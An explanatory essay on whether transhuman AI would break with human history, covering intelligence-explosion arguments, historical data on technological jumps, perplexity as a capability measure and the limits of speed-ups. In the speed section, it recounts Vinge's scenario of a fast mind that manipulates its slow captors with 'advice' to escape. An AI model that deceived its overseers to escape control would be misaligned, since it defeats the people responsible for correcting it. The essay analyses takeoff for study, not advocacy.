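# Would transhuman artificial intelligence be a discontinuity? Speed, self-improvement and the break with human history

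## Where the claim comes from and what it says

Transhuman artificial intelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds the most capable humans. Since the 1960s a small group of statisticians, computer scientists, novelists and philosophers has argued that its arrival would differ in kind from earlier advances in technology. The printing press changed what people could do with their thoughts, but people still did the thinking. These writers expect that machines that think better than people would change both how fast progress happens and how it comes about.

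What they expect is usually called a discontinuity, a break in a trend or process. The word can mean at least three things: a sudden jump on some measure, a lasting change in how fast something grows, or a change in the mechanism behind the growth. The early authors did not all have the same meaning in mind.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the term. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and traces the idea that machine intelligence would amplify itself to a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. Good introduced the term in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in a paragraph that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes at the start of *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010).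 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

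Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, added a timetable and equations. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out seven milestones, from the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched the field to a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. In the equations, artificial researchers join the human ones and make the cost of computing fall faster, so that it halves in less and less time.

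In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge shifted the focus from machines to intelligence. He argued that the break would come from creating greater-than-human intelligence by any route: a computer, a large network together with its users, a close coupling of person and machine, or improved biology. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and called it the Singularity, the point at which "our models must be discarded".

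Eliezer Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list post, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library, reading one sentence about a coming singularity in human history, and immediately deciding what to do with the rest of his life. Within months, on 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay "Staring Into the Singularity" online. Its best-known argument, which combines speed with self-improvement, is that if computing power doubles with every two years of *work*, and computers come to do the work, each doubling will take less time than the last. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) had objected to a version of this argument on a mailing list the day before the announcement, replying that computer power does not equal smartness.

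Yudkowsky's next two texts are longer and more careful. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) includes a glossary that defines much of the vocabulary. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) adds the distinction between processes that improve things and processes that improve themselves, on which most of the later argument depends.

The writers who developed this claim all offered dates. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, by Chalmers's account, predicted a singularity by 2021. Solomonoff gave intervals between milestones, which together put the last one between 2022 and 2076. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, Vinge's range ends in a few years, and Solomonoff's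 began only recently.

The word "singularity" has caused much confusion because people use it for three different ideas. The Alignment Forum's reference entry, following Yudkowsky, sorts these into schools, and one can accept any of the ideas while rejecting the others. The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that information technology grows exponentially and that extrapolating the curve leads to startling results. The event-horizon school, which goes back to Vinge, holds that once minds smarter than ours drive progress, we can no longer predict what comes next. The intelligence-explosion school uses the word for Good's feedback loop, in which intelligence produces more intelligence.

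### The terms

*Transhuman* covers a wide range. Yudkowsky's glossary puts at the near end a gap like the one between Einstein and an average person, and at the far end a gap like the one between a human and a chimpanzee. Chalmers cuts the range up more exactly, with a ladder of three rungs:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
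- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Transhuman intelligence begins at AI+. Chalmers states the case for an intelligence explosion as three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. By "soon" he means within decades.

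The ladder only makes sense if the intelligence of very different systems can be compared. Chalmers assumes this for the sake of argument and acknowledges that others might reject it. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, setting aside whether a machine that behaves intelligently is conscious or really understands anything. He also treats speed as separate from intelligence, so a mind that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent.

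Yudkowsky uses *seed AI* to mean an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. This differs a little from Good's machine, which designs its successor instead of changing its own code. *Recursive self-improvement* is a broader term that includes both. It means the process of AI helping to build better AI, whether or not humans still do most of the work.

That last clause matters because recursive self-improvement can be well under way and still stop if the humans stop working. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper divides the process into stages by who does the improving. At the lowest stage, the AI contributes about as much as an optimizing compiler, which makes a program's machine code more efficient without changing its design. At a higher stage, the AI does a significant portion of the labour, but the programmers' creativity still accounts for almost all the overall progress. At a still higher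 stage, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time for it.

The stage after all of these is what Yudkowsky calls open-ended self-improvement, where progress can continue without human programmers. At each level of intelligence, an AI can find only a limited number of ways to improve itself. If using them all makes it intelligent enough to find more, it reaches the next level and repeats the process. If not, it stops improving until it gets help. Here, an *autonomous* intelligence means one that has reached the stage of open-ended self-improvement. The term has nothing to do with free will or with robots moving about in public unsupervised.

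### Four claims in one

The thesis that transhuman AI would be a discontinuity consists of three claims, each about a different break, and a fourth that connects them.

The speed claim is about subjective time, meaning how long a human would need to do the same thinking. A mind that does a year's worth of human thinking in a day has had a subjective year. Yudkowsky starts from the fact that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 already executed billions of sequential steps in that time. He claims that with enough hardware, or good enough design, even an AI's full intelligence could run much faster than human deliberation. He does not infer that it would think millions of times faster, since it might have to use much of its speed advantage to imitate what the brain does in parallel.

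Yudkowsky distinguishes weak self-improvement from strong. In weak self-improvement, a process improves its products but stays much the same itself, as when evolution improved brains and human brains improved culture. In strong self-improvement, which he expects of a seed AI, the improvements make the improver itself more intelligent. He knows of no precedent for this, in human intelligence or in any other process.

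The claim about a break with human history is the most ambitious. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary defines the Singularity as the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and adds that anyone who had to divide the history of intelligent life from Earth with a single line would draw it there. Every thinker in the roughly fifty thousand years before that line was human. Vinge claims that we would enter a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

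The feedback claim is that these breaks trigger one another. A faster mind does more design work in each calendar year. Better designs increase speed and intelligence, so the next design comes sooner, and after enough rounds humans would no longer control the course of events. Chalmers separates two loops: a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster machines, and an intelligence explosion, in which more intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. He points out that neither logically requires the other, though he thinks the two ideas "work particularly well together".

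The speed claim and the self-improvement claim can each be true without the other. An ordinary human mind copied into a computer and run a thousand times faster would confirm the speed claim with no gain in intelligence. A machine that took forty years to redesign itself each time might confirm the self-improvement claim, but it would improve too slowly to count as an explosion.

### The passage that strings them together

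Near the end of section 3.3 of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gathers his grounds into one long sentence. Taken apart, they are these:

- Strong self-improvement differs from weak self-improvement.
- Improvements can compound. Climbing one rung may bring the means of reaching the next into view (the "ladder effect"), and one improvement may trigger others that trigger more (the "domino effect").
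- Neurons and transistors impose different limits on the subjective rate of thought.
- Minds in general can expand their hardware, as human brains cannot.
- Evolutionary history offers no reason to regard the human range as a "special slow zone or limiting point" in the development of minds.

Therefore, he concludes, we have "no current grounds" for expecting AI to linger within the human range of general intelligence.

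That conclusion is only that we have no reason to expect a long stay at the human level. This is weaker than predicting a short one, and it includes no date or rate. Earlier in the same section, Yudkowsky writes that we have no idea where open-ended self-improvement begins or how fast things would go from there. He also says that the whole discussion assumes people can build a general intelligence in the first place. In 2001 he had called an "ultrarapid takeoff" to extremely powerful AI the most likely scenario, but the 2002 passage does not depend on that stronger claim.

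Just before this sentence, Yudkowsky writes that because AIs and humans differ so much in architecture and material, he sees no reason to expect an AI's abilities to be balanced the way a person's are. An AI might be far better than us at programming and much worse at something a child finds easy. Different abilities would then pass through the human level at different times, which makes it harder to say when an AI has reached that level, let alone how long it has stayed there.

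### What became of the early texts

Yudkowsky has since revised much of this. Chalmers noted in 2010 that the web page of the 1996 essay was marked "obsolete", and that Yudkowsky's later work endorses neither its predicted date nor its argument from hardware trends. The essay's original wording is hard to establish. A LessWrong commenter on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than one updated in 2000, so the lines Hanson quoted in November 1996 are among the better evidence for the original argument.

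Yudkowsky came to regard everything he had written up to 2002 as obsolete, including the glossary and the paper that contains the passage above. He has said that the paper's theory no longer seems to him useful for building an AI, though it is still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. The grounds listed in section 3.3 depend very little on that theory, so someone who rejects it can still consider them. Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper starts again from Good's 1965 paragraph, recasts the issue as one of growth rates when a mind reinvests its abilities in itself, and ends with a section that describes the whole subject as "An Open Problem".

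## What counts as a discontinuity

The three meanings of "discontinuity" amount to separate predictions, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

A *jump* is progress on a stated measure that arrives well ahead of the measure's earlier trend. Its size is the number of years by which it beats that trend. The research group AI Impacts gives an example in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised 2020), a study of past technologies. A measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, someone builds something that scores 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years.

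A *change of growth regime* is a lasting change in how fast a quantity grows. For example, a quantity might go from growing by two units a year to growing by twenty, or from adding a fixed amount each year to multiplying by a fixed factor. Later values then lie above the old trend line, but none has to be far above the value before it.

A *change of mechanism* is a change in what produces the progress. When engineers replaced copper cables with glass fibre, the product worked on a new principle, but people still designed it. It would be a deeper change if a machine took over the engineers' job, because something new would then be making the improvements. Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement is a change of this deeper kind.

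Past technologies show several combinations. The figures below come from AI Impacts and from *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), an account of the same project by Katja Grace, who worked on it.

| Case | Jump | Growth afterwards | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Great Eastern* (ship size) | About 400 years | No larger ship for about forty years, on many measures | Mainly the scale |
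| Land speed records | None over ten years, taking all records as one linear trend | From 1.8 to 164 mph per year | Jet propulsion |
| Telecommunications, 1840–2015 | None over ten years | Smooth | A series of technologies, including optical fibre |
| Warmest superconductor, 1987 | 140 years | From 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year | A new class of materials |

The *Great Eastern* is about as pure a jump as history offers. It weighed around five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell it existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. It lost money for years. Land speed is nearly the reverse case. The pace of improvement rose about ninetyfold, but the records came so close together that none stood far from the average. (Anyone who splits the record into several shorter trends does find jumps, of 12 to 25 years.)

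None of these cases involves a new improver, but it is easy to imagine one that does. If an AI system took over a laboratory's research and worked at the same pace as the people it replaced, no graph of the laboratory's progress would show the change. Growth can also speed up without a new mechanism, since a field that doubles its staff may progress faster even if everyone works as before.

In practice, the different senses of "discontinuity" often apply to the same trend, though they need not. Grace found fairly sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is probably coming.

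### Fast growth without a break

A small equation shows how far growth can accelerate without anything breaking. Let *a* be the level of AI capability, *h* the work that humans put into improving AI, and *r* the amount that each unit of capability adds to the pace of that work. Then

da/dt = h + ra

where the left side is the speed of progress and *ra* is the AI's own contribution. Set *a* = 0 at the start, *h* = 1 and *r* = 0.5. The solution is a = 2(e^(t/2) − 1).

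At first the humans do nearly all the work. By time 0.2 capability has reached 0.21, compared with 0.20 for humans alone, a difference too small to detect with ordinary data. The AI and the humans do equal shares of the work when *a* = 2, at about time 1.4. By time 5 capability is 22, compared with 5 for humans alone, and the AI does more than nine tenths of the work. By time 10 capability is close to 295.

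This curve contains no jump, but growth still goes from almost linear to almost perfectly exponential, which is a change of growth regime by any reasonable standard, and machines replace people as the main improver. Neither change happens at a definite moment. The point where the shares are equal is a natural one to pick, but nothing happens to the curve there. Whether there is a change of regime also depends on which quantity is measured. The *speed* of progress in this model is exactly exponential from the start, doubling every 1.4 time units, so plotting speed instead of capability on a logarithmic scale would give one straight line, with no change of regime.

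Suppose instead that AI doesn't help with AI research until *a* reaches 2, and then helps as much as it did in the version without a threshold. Humans working alone get there at time 2, when the speed of progress doubles from 1 to 2. Capability still doesn't jump, but its curve has a corner at time 2. Without the threshold, capability reaches the same level earlier, at time 1.4, because AI helps all along. Gradual change can therefore mean *less* time before very capable AI, other things being equal.

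*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that collects arguments from LessWrong, draws the same distinction between fast and discontinuous growth. World output over the past ten thousand years roughly follows a single accelerating curve, so one can call the Industrial Revolution part of a continuous trend or, on the scale of millennia, a sudden break. The essay reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new growth mode, which could appear as a jump in capability or as an abrupt change in how fast capability grows. This definition is broader than AI Impacts', which covers only jumps, so people who quote one against the other can end up arguing only about definitions.

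The feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion falls on the "fast" side of this line. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses the loop in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. If each step comes only a little faster than the one before, the loop is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to people living through it.

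### The same record on different scales

In chess, the shape of progress depends on how it is measured. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Suppose that the best program gains 50 points every year while the human champion's rating stays the same. The program's rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of winning grow exponentially, by a third every year and tenfold every eight years. Its expected score follows an S-shaped curve, taking about fifteen years to climb from 10% to 90% and changing little before and after. Someone who followed only the results of championship matches would see programs lose for years and later win or draw almost every match.

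The real record is also very smooth. AI Impacts found that the top program rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Grace writes that even a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of trend stands out.

None of these scales is the single correct one. Ratings are convenient for comparing programs, while the champion presumably cares more about the odds of winning. Other technologies have the same ambiguity. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of trend in the speed of sending 140 characters across the ocean. But a 98-word message took sixteen hours, and a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but the weak evidence available shows no clear advance in explosive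 power per dollar.

Even with the measure fixed, the size of a jump depends on how one extrapolates the old trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships, whose records AI Impacts used as a stand-in, had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a form of singular growth that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Grace points out that it could hardly have been further ahead of the trend, since the curve reached infinite size about that many years later.

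### Perplexity as a yardstick

AI companies faced this problem in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. A language model first learns by predicting the next fragment of text, a stage called pretraining. The less probability it gives, on average, to the fragments that actually come next, the higher its *loss*. Perplexity expresses loss on a different scale. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations. Pachocki argues that the many methods AI developers use mostly harness intelligence that already comes from training a good predictor on a huge body of data.

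OpenAI had tracked this number privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and from GPT-3.5 onward it tested its models on internal code that it kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that produced the mathematical results, a small drop given how different the two models are.

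The loss curve also has an odd shape. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply up to GPT-6.2. There were models in between, so the fall looks more like a steep slope than a single jump. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but grants that it is possible and that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

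AI still progressed during those three flat years. The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled from many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch links the change to the rise of reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models get rewards for good outputs. It found a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024 on a benchmark from the evaluator METR that tracks how long a task AI can complete. So for roughly the same period, one measure shows a near standstill at OpenAI while another shows progress in the field speeding up.

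Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan focused on this in a reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) adds a pair in which the model with the lower loss scores worse. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149.

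Kaplan also objects to labs using the number as a limit. Developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. A cap on loss alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Because each lab tests on its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes of two labs' curves but not their levels.

Pachocki's proposal partly avoids these objections, since he asked for limits based on loss *and* other measurements. The dispute still matters for safety policy. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for limits that labs could pass only after putting safeguards in place. If loss had been the only test, a model like o1 would have passed such a limit undetected. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, raised a different difficulty,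 which is that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Nobody could have used even a perfectly smooth loss curve to predict when AI would start solving open problems in mathematics.

### How rare jumps are

AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them, examining 38 trends connected with 21 case studies that ranged from cotton gins to particle accelerators. It called a jump moderate if it equalled between ten and a hundred years of earlier progress, and large if it equalled more than a hundred. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a large one.

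Many of these came from patchy or noisy records, where a point can easily fall a century from a best guess. After the researchers set aside cases in which the old trend was too unclear to judge, ten events remained that had produced a large jump. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, and the superconductor in the table above. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and clear jump. The chance of such a jump in any given year was about one in a thousand, but these jumps accounted for around 14% of all the progress in those trends.

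Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Grace wonders whether jumps are more common in trends that few people care about. If so, a jump in one skill of an AI system should surprise us less than a jump in its overall usefulness.

Because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, they present the 32% as a loose upper bound, not an estimate for technology in general. One forecaster thought this left the interesting question unanswered and instead sampled 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. Nineteen seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the discontinuity looked big. The forecaster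 also complained that by requiring a clear earlier trend, AI Impacts excludes real cases that lack good data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

This second sample was selected more fairly but measured much more loosely, since the verdicts rest mostly on a reading of each technology's Wikipedia entry. The forecaster admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. The forecaster guessed that a third of the big cases would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave a rate of about 10% of technologies. Both exercises suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, and neither gives a precise rate for AI. AI Impacts looked at only two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years in either.

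A critic on LessWrong made a more basic objection to such studies, arguing that anyone who searches enough archives and tries enough variables can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. It would be better to ask whether the change was continuous for the people who had to respond to it. European shipbuilders may have made steady progress in large ships, but for the Aztecs the ships' arrival was abrupt.

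A recent case in AI supports the complaint. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which was about seven months ahead of trend. It was unclear how much better the model had become at finding flaws in practice.

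Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff for a moderate discontinuity. But measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in a fast-moving field. On a trend that doubles every four months, even a ten-thousandfold leap equals less than five years of progress and would not qualify. Seven months on the same trend is more than a threefold gain. For somebody who has to patch software before attackers reach it, calendar time matters most, and seven months is a lot of warning to lose.

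### Before and after human-level AI

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two hypotheses that people often discuss as one. The "sudden emergence" hypothesis is that AGI will appear abruptly. The "explosive aftermath" hypothesis is that once AGI exists, its capabilities will suddenly transform. Either could be true without the other, since AGI could arrive abruptly and then plateau for a long time, or arrive gradually and then improve explosively.

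Garfinkel considers sudden emergence the less likely of the two. If AGI comes through many small advances, its effects may be less sudden and people may have ample time to deal with the risks, so it is less urgent to concentrate only on the explosive aftermath. This is reasonable, but a gradual arrival leaves people less time if AI speeds up its own development along the way. In the equation above, AI contributed from the start and growth still became explosive.

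The best-known argument about this is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff. In an interview quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Christiano says alignment researchers roughly agree that progress will probably have exploded already by the time human-level AI exists. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens before that.

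Christiano expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. Systems that could make the economy grow by 50% a year would arrive before systems that could double it in a year, probably years before. The best reason for thinking so is that most technologies consist of many small inventions and work passably with some of them missing, so if someone can build a good version next year, someone can usually build a slightly worse one a little sooner. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows in many ways and improved for centuries.

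*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* allows for two kinds of exception to gradual progress. Powered flight arrived abruptly partly because hardly anyone was working on it. Nuclear weapons did so because a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't, however much effort goes into it. AI attracts far too much money for the first exception to apply, since somebody will build and sell slightly worse systems if they are valuable. Anyone who expects a sudden break therefore has to argue that AI has a similar all-or-nothing threshold to nuclear weapons.

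Yudkowsky gives two arguments that transhuman AI might be a discontinuity. In 2008 he wrote that when an AI improves the processes that do the improving, the result should be either a quick fizzle or runaway improvement, which he called "FOOM". Gradual improvement would require a finely balanced law of diminishing returns. His second argument comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by his figure, but differ enormously in what they can do. This weakly suggests that there is a threshold at which a mind becomes far more powerful, once the last part is in place.

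The runaway argument gives a reason to expect very fast growth once AI does most of the work, but it doesn't show that AI gives little help before then. In the equation, it supports the claim that *ra* will become large, but a sudden break also requires *r* to stay near zero until some threshold. Systems just below that threshold would have to find a few improvements and stall, while systems just above it kept improving.

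The evolutionary argument does bear on such a threshold, so Christiano's reply to it is important. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it should be no surprise if some simple changes that would have made them much better at both went unused. AI developers, he says, *are* trying to build useful minds and would make such changes early. Grace has made a similar case. When Yudkowsky first responded to it, in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he did not find it intuitive that the lack of selection for scientific ability answers the observation that hominids got good at science very quickly.

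Christiano has the stronger case, mainly because his rule about slightly worse versions fits many technologies, while Yudkowsky's threshold rests on a single disputed case. But slightly worse versions can have no effect on a particular task, as the Atlantic crossing shows. Aeroplanes improved year by year after 1903, but none of that progress affected the record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Then, in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled at once. AI research could have a similar hurdle. A system that makes one serious mistake in every long project may be of little use to a laboratory if finding the mistake takes as long as doing the work, and a modest gain in reliability could then provide a great deal of useful labour. Someone tracking reliability would see this jump coming, as someone tracking the range of aeroplanes could have in 1918.

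The answer affects how people should prepare. In a gradual takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, people have time to test systems slightly below the human level and to involve governments, and no single mistake has to be fatal. A sudden takeoff gives little warning. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that a plan in which weaker AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones could survive very fast growth if the steps stay small, but would probably fail across a large jump. Smooth growth can still leave competitors far behind. In one scenario quoted in the essay, innovation speeds up so much that a six-month lead is worth as much as a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution.

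## What changes when a mind runs faster

Faster thinking is the easiest of the claimed breaks to quantify and to exaggerate. Its unit is subjective time, the time a human would need to do the same thinking. The term applies whether or not the machine experiences anything.

An AI project can gain subjective time by running one line of thought faster or by running many in parallel. Yudkowsky counts both when he remarks that human programmers may have more subjective time to improve an AI than the AI has to improve itself, either because there are many programmers or because the AI is slow.

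A project can speed up some work equally well with one faster worker or with more workers. Suppose a reference book has twelve chapters and each takes an ordinary writer a month. One writer who works twelve times as fast finishes the book in a month, and so do twelve ordinary writers with a chapter each. But if the job is a proof with twelve month-long steps, and each step uses the result of the one before, twelve ordinary workers need a year because only one of them can work at a time. The fast worker still finishes in a month.

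A total of subjective time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the *serial speed*, which is how fast one line of thought runs, and the number of copies running at once. People outside the project mostly care about how much calendar time this thinking saves, which also depends on everything in the project that isn't thinking.

### From neurons to chips

Yudkowsky's speed argument starts from hardware. With its assumptions filled in, it runs like this:

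1. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so even the simplest human thought can't go through more than about 200 steps in a row each second.
2. Computer chips take billions of steps in a row each second.
3. A suitably programmed computer can think.
4. Thinking on a chip doesn't need so many extra steps that they use up the chip's advantage.
5. Therefore a mind running on chips could think much faster than a person.

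The first two premises are facts about hardware, and anyone discussing transhuman AI has already granted the third for the sake of argument. The fourth is the weak one. A chip that takes two billion steps a second is ten million times faster than a neuron, but that doesn't make it ten million times faster than a brain, because the brain's 10^14 or so synapses, the connections between neurons, all work at once. Yudkowsky treats each signal at a synapse as roughly one arithmetical operation. If every synapse carried 200 signals a second, the brain would perform 2 × 10^16 operations a second. On this count, a single processor doing two billion operations a second, one after another, would need ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to do what the brain does in one second.

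The real gap is smaller, since neurons seldom fire at their top rate and nobody would try to run a mind on one processor. Still, the calculation shows why Yudkowsky writes that an AI may have to "burn" serial speed to imitate the brain's parallelism. He adds that neurons can't trade parallelism for serial speed. A person doing long division can't speed it up by using the neurons that handle vision.

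This is why his claim about an AI's full intelligence is so modest. He expects more of routine, uncreative deliberation, which needs little parallel work and might run orders of magnitude faster than the AI's harder thinking. Optimizing compilers are an early example of the routine kind. They don't understand the programs they work on, but they are fast and tedium doesn't affect them, so they can optimize low-level details far more thoroughly than a programmer could in the same time. Programmers have mostly stopped doing that work by hand.

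None of this shows how much faster a whole mind could run. People who discuss the subject often assume a factor of a million, at which a subjective year takes about 32 seconds. That figure is useful for exploring what speed would do, as long as readers treat it as an assumption.

### A fast dog and a fast human

Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that thinks much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. He finds it hard to say what it would be like, but thinks the difference is profound. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog. At a millionfold speed-up, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably gain only more experience of being a dog. Vinge allows that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better, but much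 of the improvement would then come from the rewiring.

The dog example is a good argument against the idea that speed can make up for a missing ability. It is a poorer guide to what a fast human mind could do because, unlike dogs, people can use extra time to write things down, learn a new subject and find the mistake in last year's reasoning. Humans went from stone tools to computer chips in roughly fifty thousand years with much the same brains, and at a millionfold speed-up those years would pass in about 18 days. But that progress took billions of people and an enormous amount of experimenting with real materials, so nobody should expect one fast mind to repeat it in 18 days.

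Vinge made a related point on a mailing list in 1998. If people copied their minds into computers and only turned up the clock rate, they would look superhuman from the outside but would not become much greater within themselves. Even if they were immortal, they would still be limited by the original design.

Vinge's best-known example of weak superhumanity is a prisoner confined to a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge has little doubt that, after a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" to give the masters whose side effect was the prisoner's release. But three of the prisoner's years take only 95 seconds of the masters' time, long enough for a person to read about 400 words. The prisoner has years to polish a single page, then waits almost two more years for every minute the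 masters spend thinking it over.

Speed lets the prisoner prepare for every likely reply and gives it a huge advantage whenever the masters have to respond quickly. But persuading people, or learning from what they do next, still happens at human speed. Vinge guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would be more than 57,000 subjective years.

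A mind that is only faster would think in the same way as a person, so it could be a break with human history only if its results arrived much sooner. That would be a change of growth regime. Whether results would arrive much sooner depends on how long the parts of the work other than thinking take.

### The parts that stay slow

The main objection to the speed claim is that physical processes do not speed up when a mind does. Bacteria divide and concrete sets at the same rate however fast a mind thinks. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one, a one-day experiment would last 2.7 subjective years. At a millionfold speed-up, an hour in the laboratory would last 114 subjective years, and even light would seem to take a day and a half to circle the Earth.

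Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on the part someone can speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the fast part shrinks from *p* to *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project therefore runs faster by a factor of

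S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a project is thinking and the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the overall speed-up is S = 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. A project that used to take a year would take about 37 days, with only eight hours spent thinking. If thinking makes up 99% of the project, the speed-up is about 91.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
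|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

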